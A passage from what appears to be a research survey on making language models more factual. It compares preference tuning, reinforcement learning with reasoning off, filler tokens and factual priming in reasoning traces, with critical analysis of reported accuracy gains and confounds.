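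The human checkers also used Wikipedia as the standard, and the choice of source affects measured accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) graded biographies against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Accuracy was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia, because true claims that the article did not support counted as errors. Tuning with FactScore may therefore teach a model to prefer the kinds of facts that Wikipedia articles contain.

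Tuning also changed the models' writing style. GPT-4 rated the FactScore-tuned model as less conversational than the SFT model on 31 of 40 questions for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2. The tuned models wrote simpler sentences, and some of their biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

### More true claims or fewer doubtful ones

A model can raise its accuracy by stating more true facts or by leaving out facts it is unsure of. Both help a reader who wants to avoid errors, but only the first would show better recall.

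Most of Llama-1's gain on biographies fits omission. With FactScore tuning, false claims fell by 8.4 per biography and true ones rose by 1.0. If tuning had simply deleted those false claims and changed nothing else, the share of correct claims would have risen from 53% to 79%. The extra true claims bring it to 80%. (These shares come from the average counts, so they differ a little from the accuracies in the table.)

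The Llama-2 results are better evidence of recall. After preference tuning, the model stated 4.9 more true claims per biography than the SFT version, an increase of 40%, and 3.2 fewer false ones. But Llama-2-Chat, which comes from the same pre-trained model, stated even more true claims. The pre-trained model therefore evidently already contained the facts, and the SFT version may have left many of them out because it imitated the short biographies in its training data.

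On medical questions, FactScore tuning mainly reduced errors. False claims fell by 1.8 per answer for Llama-1 and 3.3 for Llama-2, while true claims rose by 0.1 and 0.8.

Confidence-based tuning relied more on leaving claims out. In biographies, true claims fell by 3.2 for Llama-1 and 0.9 for Llama-2, while false claims fell by 9.2 and 3.1. On medical questions, Llama-1 made more true claims but also more false ones. This is consistent with a scorer that rewards a model for choosing familiar subjects without checking whether the claims about them are true.

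However, net counts can fail to show where a true claim has replaced a false one. In one pair of sample biographies, the SFT model gives Mumbai as the birthplace of the businessman Mukesh Ambani, while the FactScore-tuned model correctly gives Aden, Yemen. Deletion cannot explain this change. But these are single samples, and the SFT model might have named Aden on another try.

### A long answer as its own context

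Even with the reasoning trace turned off, the earlier sentences of a long answer might help a model recall a fact. When a model writes the fifth sentence of a biography, its prediction depends on the four before it. Naming the person's company and father may make the birthplace easier to produce, much as a reasoning trace might. An early mistake could also lead to later ones.

The Ambani biographies show how tuning might affect this. The SFT version opens with his birth, while the FactScore-tuned version first describes his business and wealth and gives his birthplace in the third sentence. If tuning taught the model to begin with facts it is likely to get right, it would generate later claims from a more reliable context. The new order could also just be a change in style.

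Tian and colleagues did not test whether the gain depends on the earlier sentences in a biography, but their pipeline already turns claims into separate questions. An experimenter could ask the model those questions without the biography, before and after tuning. If accuracy rose as much as it did in the biographies, the earlier sentences would be unnecessary for the gain. If it rose only within a biography, the long answer would be serving partly as reasoning.

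### FLAME

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) repeated the basic experiment in *FLAME* and extended it to a 70-billion-parameter model. They describe DPO as a substitute for reinforcement learning. In a pilot study, they trained Llama-2-7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. DPO on the model's own answers, using preference pairs selected with FactScore, raised accuracy from 37.9% to 41.6%. True claims rose from 13.4 to 15.4 per biography, and false claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7.

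The later study also found a gain, but it was 3.7 points, compared with 19 in Tian and colleagues' study for a model of the same family and size. Part of the difference may be because Tian and colleagues used well-known people, while the later test set includes obscure ones, about whom a 7-billion-parameter model has probably stored little. The two studies also used different fact-checking models.

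The pilot also tried preferred answers from a version of Llama-2 that could look facts up. That version's biographies were much more accurate (55.4%), but training the model with DPO to prefer them to its own reduced its accuracy to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to assert things it does not know. The preference pairs seem to help only when they draw on facts the model has already encoded.

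For the 70-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues separated factual preferences from ordinary ones, which reward following instructions well. Ordinary DPO made biographies longer and lowered their accuracy from 44.7% to 42.3%, while false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0. DPO on factual pairs alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 47.1%, but true claims fell from 21.1 to 19.8, so the model became more accurate on biographies by making fewer claims. On general fact-seeking requests from the Alpaca set, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 48.2% and true claims rose from 16.7 to 17.5.

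The full FLAME recipe combines both kinds of pairs and adds a new supervised stage that trains the model on its own answers to factual prompts and on human answers to the rest. It scored 47.9% on biographies, 5.6 points above the standard recipe. The supervised stage accounts for 4.0 of those points, and the factual pairs add the other 1.6.

### Newer models

Ordinary preference training also tends to reduce accuracy in more recent models. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Standard DPO raised the share of answers with noticeable errors in five of them. Chaduvula and colleagues then labelled each answer as factual or not, reversed the preference in any pair that ranked a false answer above a true one, and gave extra weight to pairs that differ in factuality.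 This reduced the share of faulty answers in six of the seven models, including a drop from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the test, so some of this gain may reflect that model's biases. On TruthfulQA, a separate test about common misconceptions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice questions.

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues replaced Tian and colleagues' confidence scorer with one that needs less computation. They sample 30 answers to a prompt, treat each sentence as a claim and group similar sentences across the answers. An answer gains one point for each sentence that matches at least one other and loses one point for each that matches none. They then use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a DPO pair. On biographies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 55.9% to 58.0% and Phi-3-mini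 from 41.7% to 51.8%.

The two models became more accurate in different ways. Llama-3, whose accuracy improved less, wrote longer biographies with about five more true claims and two more false ones. Phi-3 wrote shorter biographies with about 19 fewer false claims and two fewer true ones. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues suggest that the scorer more often scored Phi-3's shorter answers higher because Phi-3 is less consistent across samples.

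Answer length is a general problem for this kind of training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues explain that removing false statements shortens an answer, so the preferred answer in a pair is often the shorter one and DPO can teach the model brevity instead of accuracy. They therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* more simply pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring sampled answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) measures how far the two answers in a pair agree on the facts, which helps separate factual differences from stylistic ones.

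With matched lengths, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.0% to 67.8% over six sets of long-answer prompts, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 25.7 per answer. But the trained model reasoned before answering and the original did not, so the 22.8 points combine the effects of training and reasoning. The answers also became less useful: a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. (Online training, covered later, avoided that loss.)

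In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (May 2026) tested one method of training for summarisation on older and newer models. They built pairs of similarly worded summaries and kept those on which two automatic metrics agreed. On news articles, a consistency score out of 100 rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, an older and much smaller model, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The newer models had less room to improve, but they also closed a smaller share of the gap to 100. Ye and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model gained least because the metrics were applied only to its final summary and missed errors in its reasoning trace. Because the model is given the source article, these scores measure faithfulness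 to a text, not recall.

The least favourable evidence comes from Amatya and colleagues, who rebuilt five later factuality methods, including FLAME but not Tian and colleagues' own. Their 70-billion-parameter version of FLAME scored 54.6% on biographies after the supervised stage and 54.2% after DPO. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and compared the results on common tests. Apart from one small gain and one apparent gain that was an artefact of very short answers, no method significantly improved on the original model. These runs were shorter than the originals, adjusted only a small set of added weights and used one seed each, so they may understate what the methods can do. FactAlign, another of the five methods, has its own released model, which did improve on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 32.4 supported claims per answer instead of 30.5 and 12.0 unsupported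 ones instead of 14.7.

The table collects the biography results. The studies test models on biographies of different people and use different graders, so only the change within a row is meaningful. For the two models in the study by Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, the claim counts are the average accuracy multiplied by the average number of claims.

| Study | Model | Accuracy | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
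|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Llama-1-7B | 56.8% → 81.2% | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 70.1% → 89.5% | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 37.9% → 41.6% | 13.4 → 15.4 | 21.8 → 20.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, factual pairs only | Llama-2-70B | 44.7% → 47.1% | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
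| Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |
| Amatya and colleagues, FLAME recipe | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.1% → 33.8% | 12.0 → 10.6 | 15.6 → 12.9 |

Accuracy usually rose in larger and newer models, but by much less than in the original study. This may be because recent models have already had extensive post-training. Tian and colleagues' biography results fit this explanation, with gains of 24 points for Llama-1, 19 for Llama-2 and 8 for Llama-2-Chat. No study has tested the explanation by varying the earlier training of a single model.

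Amatya and colleagues also tested their tuned models on short questions. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 3.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and declined to answer 81%. After tuning with the FLAME recipe, it answered 3.2% correctly and declined 85%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it did not recall more facts. DPO also produced only small gains on short questions in 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues, who obtained much larger gains when the model learned from new answers generated during training.

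## Reinforcement learning with reasoning switched off

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of reinforcement learning on factual recall. They trained models on short closed-book questions that each take one step to answer, and told the models to reply with a single entity. Unlike a biography, a one-entity reply has no earlier sentences that could help the model recall the fact, and the model cannot raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims.

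### The training

Yang and colleagues used three main models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which had already been through general post-training. They trained each model separately on four benchmarks, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, 10,000 from Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA.

The model sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1.0. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if the meaning matched and 0 otherwise. GRPO then adjusted the weights. Training made eight passes through 10,000 questions, which produced 400,000 sampled answers. The settings were the same for every model and benchmark, so the results do not depend on tuning each run separately. In the tests, the models answered with greedy decoding.

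### Removing shared facts

Suppose the training set asks when the Titanic went down and the test set asks in what year the RMS Titanic sank. A model could answer the test question by memorizing the training answer. Yang and colleagues removed such test questions in two stages:

1. An embedding model turned every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings had similar lists. For each test question, software found the ten closest training questions and kept those with a similarity above 0.8.
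2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each remaining pair asked for the same fact. If any pair did, the test question was dropped.

A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an answer. Two questions share a fact only if they ask for the same relation of the same subject. A person's birth date and birthplace are therefore different facts. The author of the Harry Potter series and the creator of Hermione Granger are also different facts, although the answer to both is J.K. Rowling. The filter removed 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, 511 of 11,313 from TriviaQA, 322 of 9,011 from PopQA and 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA.

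This definition is narrow. It allows the Hermione question in training and the Harry Potter question in the test set, even though training on the first could make "J.K. Rowling" a more likely answer to the second. Read literally, it also allows a test question that reverses a training question, such as which series Rowling wrote. But if leftover overlap explained the gains, supervised fine-tuning on the same questions should have improved accuracy too. Fine-tuning led to memorization of the training answers, yet accuracy on Natural Questions changed by only −0.7 to +2.6 points.

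### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.54 → 69.89 | 30.15 → 46.39 | 23.52 → 31.44 | 5.43 → 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.86 → 65.85 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 3.56 → 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.39 → 59.94 | 21.42 → 34.12 | 16.96 → 22.27 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

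All three models improved on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, by an average of 10 points. The gains were largest on Natural Questions, at 13 to 16 points.

These gains are too large to be explained by which questions happened to be in the test. After training, Llama answered about 536 more of the 3,300 Natural Questions correctly. Even if training had made every previously correct answer wrong, McNemar's statistic would be above 113, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84. Yang and colleagues do not report repeat runs with other random seeds, but one lucky run could not produce gains in nine combinations of model and benchmark.

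The reported average relative gain is about 27% across all twelve pairs of model and benchmark. Without SimpleQA, the average is about 36%.

Relative gains can be misleading when the starting score is very low. OLMo's 22% relative gain on SimpleQA amounts to about 17 more correct answers out of 2,192, while Llama's relative gain of only 10% on TriviaQA amounts to nearly 700 more out of 10,802.

On SimpleQA itself, Llama gave about 15 fewer correct answers after training and Qwen about six fewer, and changes this small could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how rarely the untrained models produce a correct answer that training could reinforce. The size of SimpleQA's training set, which was the smallest, is unlikely to be the main reason, because training on the larger benchmarks also did little to improve SimpleQA scores.

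After training, Llama scores 69.9% on TriviaQA, still below the 74.7% it scored without training in *Beyond Math and Code*. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model adapting to a prompt that initially suited it poorly.

### Other benchmarks, sizes and algorithms

Yang and colleagues also trained models on one benchmark and tested them on another, again removing shared facts. Excluding SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-7B improved on every pair of benchmarks, and the other two models improved on almost all. The gain therefore does not depend on the topics or phrasing of one benchmark. However, all the tests used the same prompt and grader, so learning to give short, acceptable answers would also carry over from one benchmark to another.

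Larger models gained about as much as small ones. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 34.12% | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.24% | 41.88% | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.94% | 42.06% | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.64% | 49.61% | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.42% | 43.58% | 12.2 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched the 72-billion-parameter model before training. The larger model still gained 15 points from training, so greater size alone had not solved the recall problem. The last model in the table is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token.

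The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yang and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing answers within a group, as GRPO does. Accuracy was 46.4% for Llama, 37.1% for OLMo and 32.5% for Qwen, compared with 46.4%, 36.9% and 34.1% under GRPO. The similar results also make it less likely that the GRPO results came from a lucky run.

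### Newly taught facts

With an ordinary benchmark, researchers cannot be sure which facts a model has stored. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, reduced this uncertainty by teaching a model new documents first. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on passages and synthetic text about them, then trained it with GRPO on closed-book questions, prompting it to answer directly and concisely.

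Next they subtracted the model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterwards. They added this difference, which they call a skill vector, to a copy of the model that had learned other passages by fine-tuning alone. The copy had no reinforcement learning on those passages, so any improvement had to come from something more general than the facts in the reinforcement learning questions.

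On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset used here without its passages, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 56.9% when the model learned one passage at a time. When it learned 2,067 passages together, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 49.2%. On LooGLE, whose documents average more than 21,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 38.1%, averaged over three runs.

Tang and colleagues also compared the skill vector with reinforcement learning on the target documents. On ten LooGLE documents, 100 steps of this reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 32.9% to 46.2%, while the skill vector alone raised it to 44.6%. Most of the gain therefore did not require reinforcement learning on the facts in those documents. As with transfer between benchmarks, some of the gain could still come from better wording of answers.

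### Prompted reasoning and voting

Yang and colleagues also compared their trained models with untrained ones that used either step-by-step prompting or majority voting. Voting helped little, whether it used 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers. Step-by-step prompting helped more, but inconsistently across models and benchmarks. The trained models, answering directly, beat both alternatives in all nine combinations of model and benchmark compared.

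In this comparison, training beat prompted reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not train any model to reason before answering, so the result does not show whether training works better with or without reasoning.

Prompted reasoning may also be a weak baseline here, because the three main models are general instruction-following models, and a model built to reason may benefit more from a reasoning trace. In the tests by Ma and Hewitt, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA by about 15 points before any further training. In the study by Yang and colleagues, answer-only reinforcement learning raised scores on the same benchmark by 6 to 11 points. This comparison is rough because the models and graders differ, but it is a reason not to conclude that training generally helps more than reasoning.

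### Did reasoning stay off?

A model might gradually start reasoning inside its answer during training, even though the prompt tells it not to. The prompt used by Yang and colleagues asks for brevity, but the reward does not depend on length. Their grading instructions allow a longer answer if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, so a model could earn the reward by writing a few related facts first. The simplest check would be to compare answer lengths before and after training, but they do not report these.

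This kind of drift does happen in mathematics. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three hybrid Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. Several of their settings match those of Yang and colleagues, including GRPO with five responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43% on 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its average response also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common. The original model reached 74% with reasoning on.

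To find the cause of the gain, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. As the trained model generated its answers, they replaced that part with the original model's values, which removed 75% of the gain. Much of the apparent improvement without reasoning therefore came from the model using its existing reasoning in the mode meant to switch it off.

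The same effect is probably weaker on one-entity questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the training signal, because the mathematics responses that GRPO reinforced tended to resemble reasoning more than the ones it suppressed. Five short names differ much less in how closely they resemble reasoning than five long solutions do. The three main models in the factual study also lack a separate reasoning mode that could carry over into their direct answers.

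### A rerun with facts in the prompt

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran the answer-only method as a baseline for their own method and got much weaker results. They trained models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy changed by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.3 points respectively.

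This experiment differed from the closed-book one in its prompts and training budget, so it is not a replication. The prompt contained up to ten retrieved facts related to the question, after software had removed any that included the answer. The stated training budget was one pass through about 14,000 questions, instead of eight passes through 10,000. The result still suggests that training on multi-step questions may do little for recall on single-step questions.

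The rerun also gives some evidence about side effects. After answer-only training, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 92.0% to 91.3%, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at 70.8%.

Ying and colleagues included another baseline, standard GRPO, and tested it with reasoning both off and on. The model seems to have reasoned during this training, because the same scores appear in their table for a version that keeps only the reasoning stage of their own method. For Qwen3-8B, this gives five of the six cells needed to separate training from reasoning:

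| Training | Reasoning in test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 30.8% | 50.9% | 19.6% |
| None | On | 33.8% | 60.1% | 22.3% |
| Answer-only | Off | 32.0% | 51.9% | 20.3% |
| Standard GRPO | Off | 35.7% | 61.4% | 22.5% |
| Standard GRPO | On | 34.1% | 61.2% | 22.4% |

On TriviaQA, standard GRPO raised the accuracy of direct answers by 10.5 points and that of reasoned answers by only 1.1, an interaction of −9.4 points. The gains from training and from reasoning overlapped almost completely, since the model's direct answers after training were about as accurate as its reasoned answers before training.

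The model may have learned to recall facts without the reasoning trace it previously needed, or it may have started to reason inside its direct answers, as the same model did in the mathematics experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Answer lengths would help distinguish between these explanations.

Standard GRPO also did better than answer-only training on all three benchmarks. That comparison is confounded by a difference in rewards, which came from a 72-billion-parameter judge in answer-only training and from a mixture of exact match and word overlap in standard GRPO. The pattern also did not extend to Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores changed by at most 1.3 points under standard GRPO, with or without reasoning.

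### Training with and without reasoning

A cleaner comparison is to train one copy of a model to answer directly and another to reason first, then test both. *OraclePhys* (2026) reports such a comparison in structural mechanics. The directly trained copy scored 76.0% on 150 test problems and the reasoning copy 70.7%, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.27). The reasoning copy also started at a disadvantage, because earlier fine-tuning had left the model unable to finish its reasoning, and repairing this lowered its score by 7.3 points before reinforcement learning began.

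In image recognition, *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses training without reasoning by default, citing earlier evidence that it can beat training with reasoning on classification, especially in small models. Naming the species in a picture resembles one-step recall in that neither needs a chain of deductions, but it is not closed-book question answering.

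For factual questions, results with and without reasoning mostly come from separate studies. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on TriviaQA with reasoning on, and accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues found gains two to three times as large on TriviaQA without reasoning. But Atmakuru and Goyal used 3,609 training questions and two passes, and most of their models had already learned to reason, so the difference cannot be attributed to reasoning during training.

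They did find a drawback to training with reasoning on. Some traces contained false statements but ended in a correct answer, and in later multiple-choice tests the models chose those statements more often, by 4.0 points on average for TriviaQA. The models did not choose false statements about questions outside the training set more often. A one-entity answer has no trace to contain such errors, so training with reasoning off may have this advantage even if training with reasoning on turns out to give equal or higher accuracy.

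## Reasoning switched on and off without further training

In March 2026, Gekhman and colleagues measured what reasoning adds without further training by switching it on and off in three hybrid models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They tested the models on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions come from templates. They kept only four templates, whose questions have clear answers that are hard to guess. These ask which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and whom a person married.

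### Correct answers within reach

Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k for *k* from 1 to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets. The gap often grew with *k*, and pass@k sometimes nearly doubled, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

If reasoning only raised the probability of answers that the model already gave fairly often, 100 direct samples would include nearly all of them and the two curves would converge. The curves stayed apart, so reasoning seems to produce answers that the model almost never gives directly. Some of these answers may just have been too rare to appear in 100 direct samples. More varied output could also add some lucky guesses, particularly on questions about dates and numbers, but the four EntityQuestions templates allow few of these.

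To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the whole curve into one number. If $R_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on and $D_k$ is pass@k with reasoning off, it is

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100}k\left(\frac{R_k}{D_k}-1\right)$$

Ω is an average of the relative gains for *k* from 1 to 100, weighted by *k*. Values of *k* above 50 carry 75% of the weight, while the accuracy of a single answer carries 1/5,050. Ω was higher for less capable models, and higher on SimpleQA Verified than on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that weaker models store more facts that they fail to produce directly. Part of the pattern may come from the use of relative gains, because a gain of five percentage points counts as 50% from a base of 10% but only 10% from a base of 50%.

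Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more with complex questions, which SimpleQA Verified labels as needing reasoning or several steps, than with simple ones. A larger gain on complex questions would be expected if reasoning helped by breaking them into steps. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains on complex and simple questions overlapped, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. With only about 100 complex questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference. However, the overall gain does not depend on complex questions, because simple ones make up about 90% of the set and results on them also improved.

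### Filler in place of the trace

One explanation for the gain on simple questions is that reasoning adds computation. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately has a single pass to get from the end of the question to the first token of the answer. Each token of a reasoning trace adds another pass, and later tokens can use the intermediate results of earlier ones.

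Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash with the "Let me think." filler described earlier. Single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with filler as long as the original trace. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Full-length filler also consistently beat a single "Let me think." on pass@k, so being in reasoning mode does not explain the whole benefit.

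For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. In its reasoning, the model only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. Full-length filler also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer.

On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but results then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. An unusually long run of repeated text may disrupt the answer because it is so unlike anything in training.

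Filler also helps some models from other developers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested open models on tasks such as adding two recalled numbers or finding a letter in a recalled name. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a model does not need that training to benefit. It also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when an empty reasoning section suppressed its usual trace. A large Qwen3 model improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task but not on addition. Filler helped only when it came after the question, which is consistent with the model using the extra tokens to work on the question.

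### How much of the gain filler recovers

Gekhman and colleagues report that single answers with real reasoning traces are correct 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The gain from filler is an estimated 77% of the gain from real traces on SimpleQA Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions.

However, the scores do not seem to cover the same questions. The scores for real traces come from a separate analysis that dropped some questions, leaving 975 and 961, while the filler scores appear to cover all 1,000. Assuming the model got every dropped question wrong in every sample gives a lower bound on the real-trace scores for all 1,000 questions, and assuming it always got them right gives an upper bound.

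| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Full-length filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real traces, on the questions kept | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Real traces, possible range on all 1,000 | 27.2–29.7% | 54.7–58.6% |
| Share of the gain that filler recovers | 62–85% | 75–108% |

A share above 100% would mean that filler did slightly better than real traces. The upper ends of the ranges are more likely because the analysis excluded questions, probably hard ones, for which the model never wrote a trace with only correct facts.

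Filler therefore recovers most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, although this share includes any benefit from being in reasoning mode. At large *k*, however, real traces stayed well above filler on Ω at every filler length tested. The content of a trace thus seems to add fairly little to the accuracy of one answer, but much more to the range of facts the model can reach in many attempts.

### Related facts as a cue

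The content of the reasoning might help by supplying related facts that make the answer easier to produce, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They noticed that reasoning traces for simple questions rarely contained deductions and instead listed candidate answers, related facts or plans for a search.

To isolate the facts, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro list the concrete statements in each trace. Further prompts removed statements that repeated the question, gave the correct answer, or gave the model's final answer. The researchers then gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the question and the remaining statements, with reasoning off. In the control condition, the list was replaced by the sentence "There is no factual information in the context.", repeated to the same length.

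The list of facts raised pass@k considerably more than the filler did on both question sets. Both conditions used the same mode and the same amount of text, so the benefit must come from the list's content. The model did better still when reasoning was on and the list replaced the reasoning trace, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with much less text.

One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. It correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings from its own reasoning trace, but named the seventh king when given filler text of the same length.

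The lists could still reveal the answer, because the main filter kept statements that mentioned it in some other connection. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler. Even so, if the model had already arrived at an answer when it wrote the trace, the remaining facts may describe that answer without naming it. The experiment shows that the facts help once the model has written them, but the model may have partly worked out the answer while writing the original trace.

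### False facts in a trace

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct, and discarded traces with no facts or with facts that the checker could not confirm or refute. The table shows how often each kind of trace led to a correct answer.

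| | Clean traces | Traces with at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Difficult questions could account for much of this gap, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The checker may also contribute, because it was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so true but obscure facts could count as false. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small could miss an error rate of 10%.

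Gekhman and colleagues then compared clean and faulty traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each and leaving out those that the model always or never answered correctly in both groups. They plotted each remaining question on a graph, with the accuracy of its clean traces on the horizontal axis and that of its faulty traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which they take as evidence that false facts are associated with wrong answers even at the same level of difficulty.

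However, sampling error alone can produce a slope below 1, because random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. Suppose that false facts have no effect, that the true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each question has *n* clean traces. The true accuracies then have a variance of 1/12, and sampling adds an average error variance of 1/(6*n*). The expected slope is

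$$\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/(6n)}=\frac{n}{n+2}$$

This gives 0.83 for ten clean traces and 0.96 for 50. Sampling error could explain a good part of the result, but perhaps not all of it, because many questions probably had well over ten clean traces. The average difference between clean and faulty traces within each question would be a more direct measure. To show that false facts cause wrong answers, an experimenter would also need to insert a false fact into a clean trace and regenerate the answer.

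Gekhman and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a system kept only certain traces. Keeping those that contained facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping those with only correct facts raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. A system with web search could simply look up the answer, so the result is mainly useful as a guide to training. A developer could, for example, reward a model for correct facts in its traces as well as for correct answers. (Whether a model also learns false facts from its traces during training is a separate question.)

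### Facts that models store but do not recall

Gekhman and colleagues infer that a model has stored a fact if it can produce that fact with reasoning on. Calderon and colleagues tested storage separately. They built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models with and without reasoning. Each model answered every question eight times in each setting, for a total of about 4.5 million responses.

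Two of the ten questions are the encoding tasks, which give the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. In one, the model completes the unfinished sentence, and in the other, it answers a direct question that replaces that sentence. Four more questions measure recall without the passage, and the last four are multiple-choice versions of those recall questions.

The table shows the results for seven of the models as percentages of all facts. The last column is the share of facts that a model had encoded but recalled only with reasoning on. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models had no special training for reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason.

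| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
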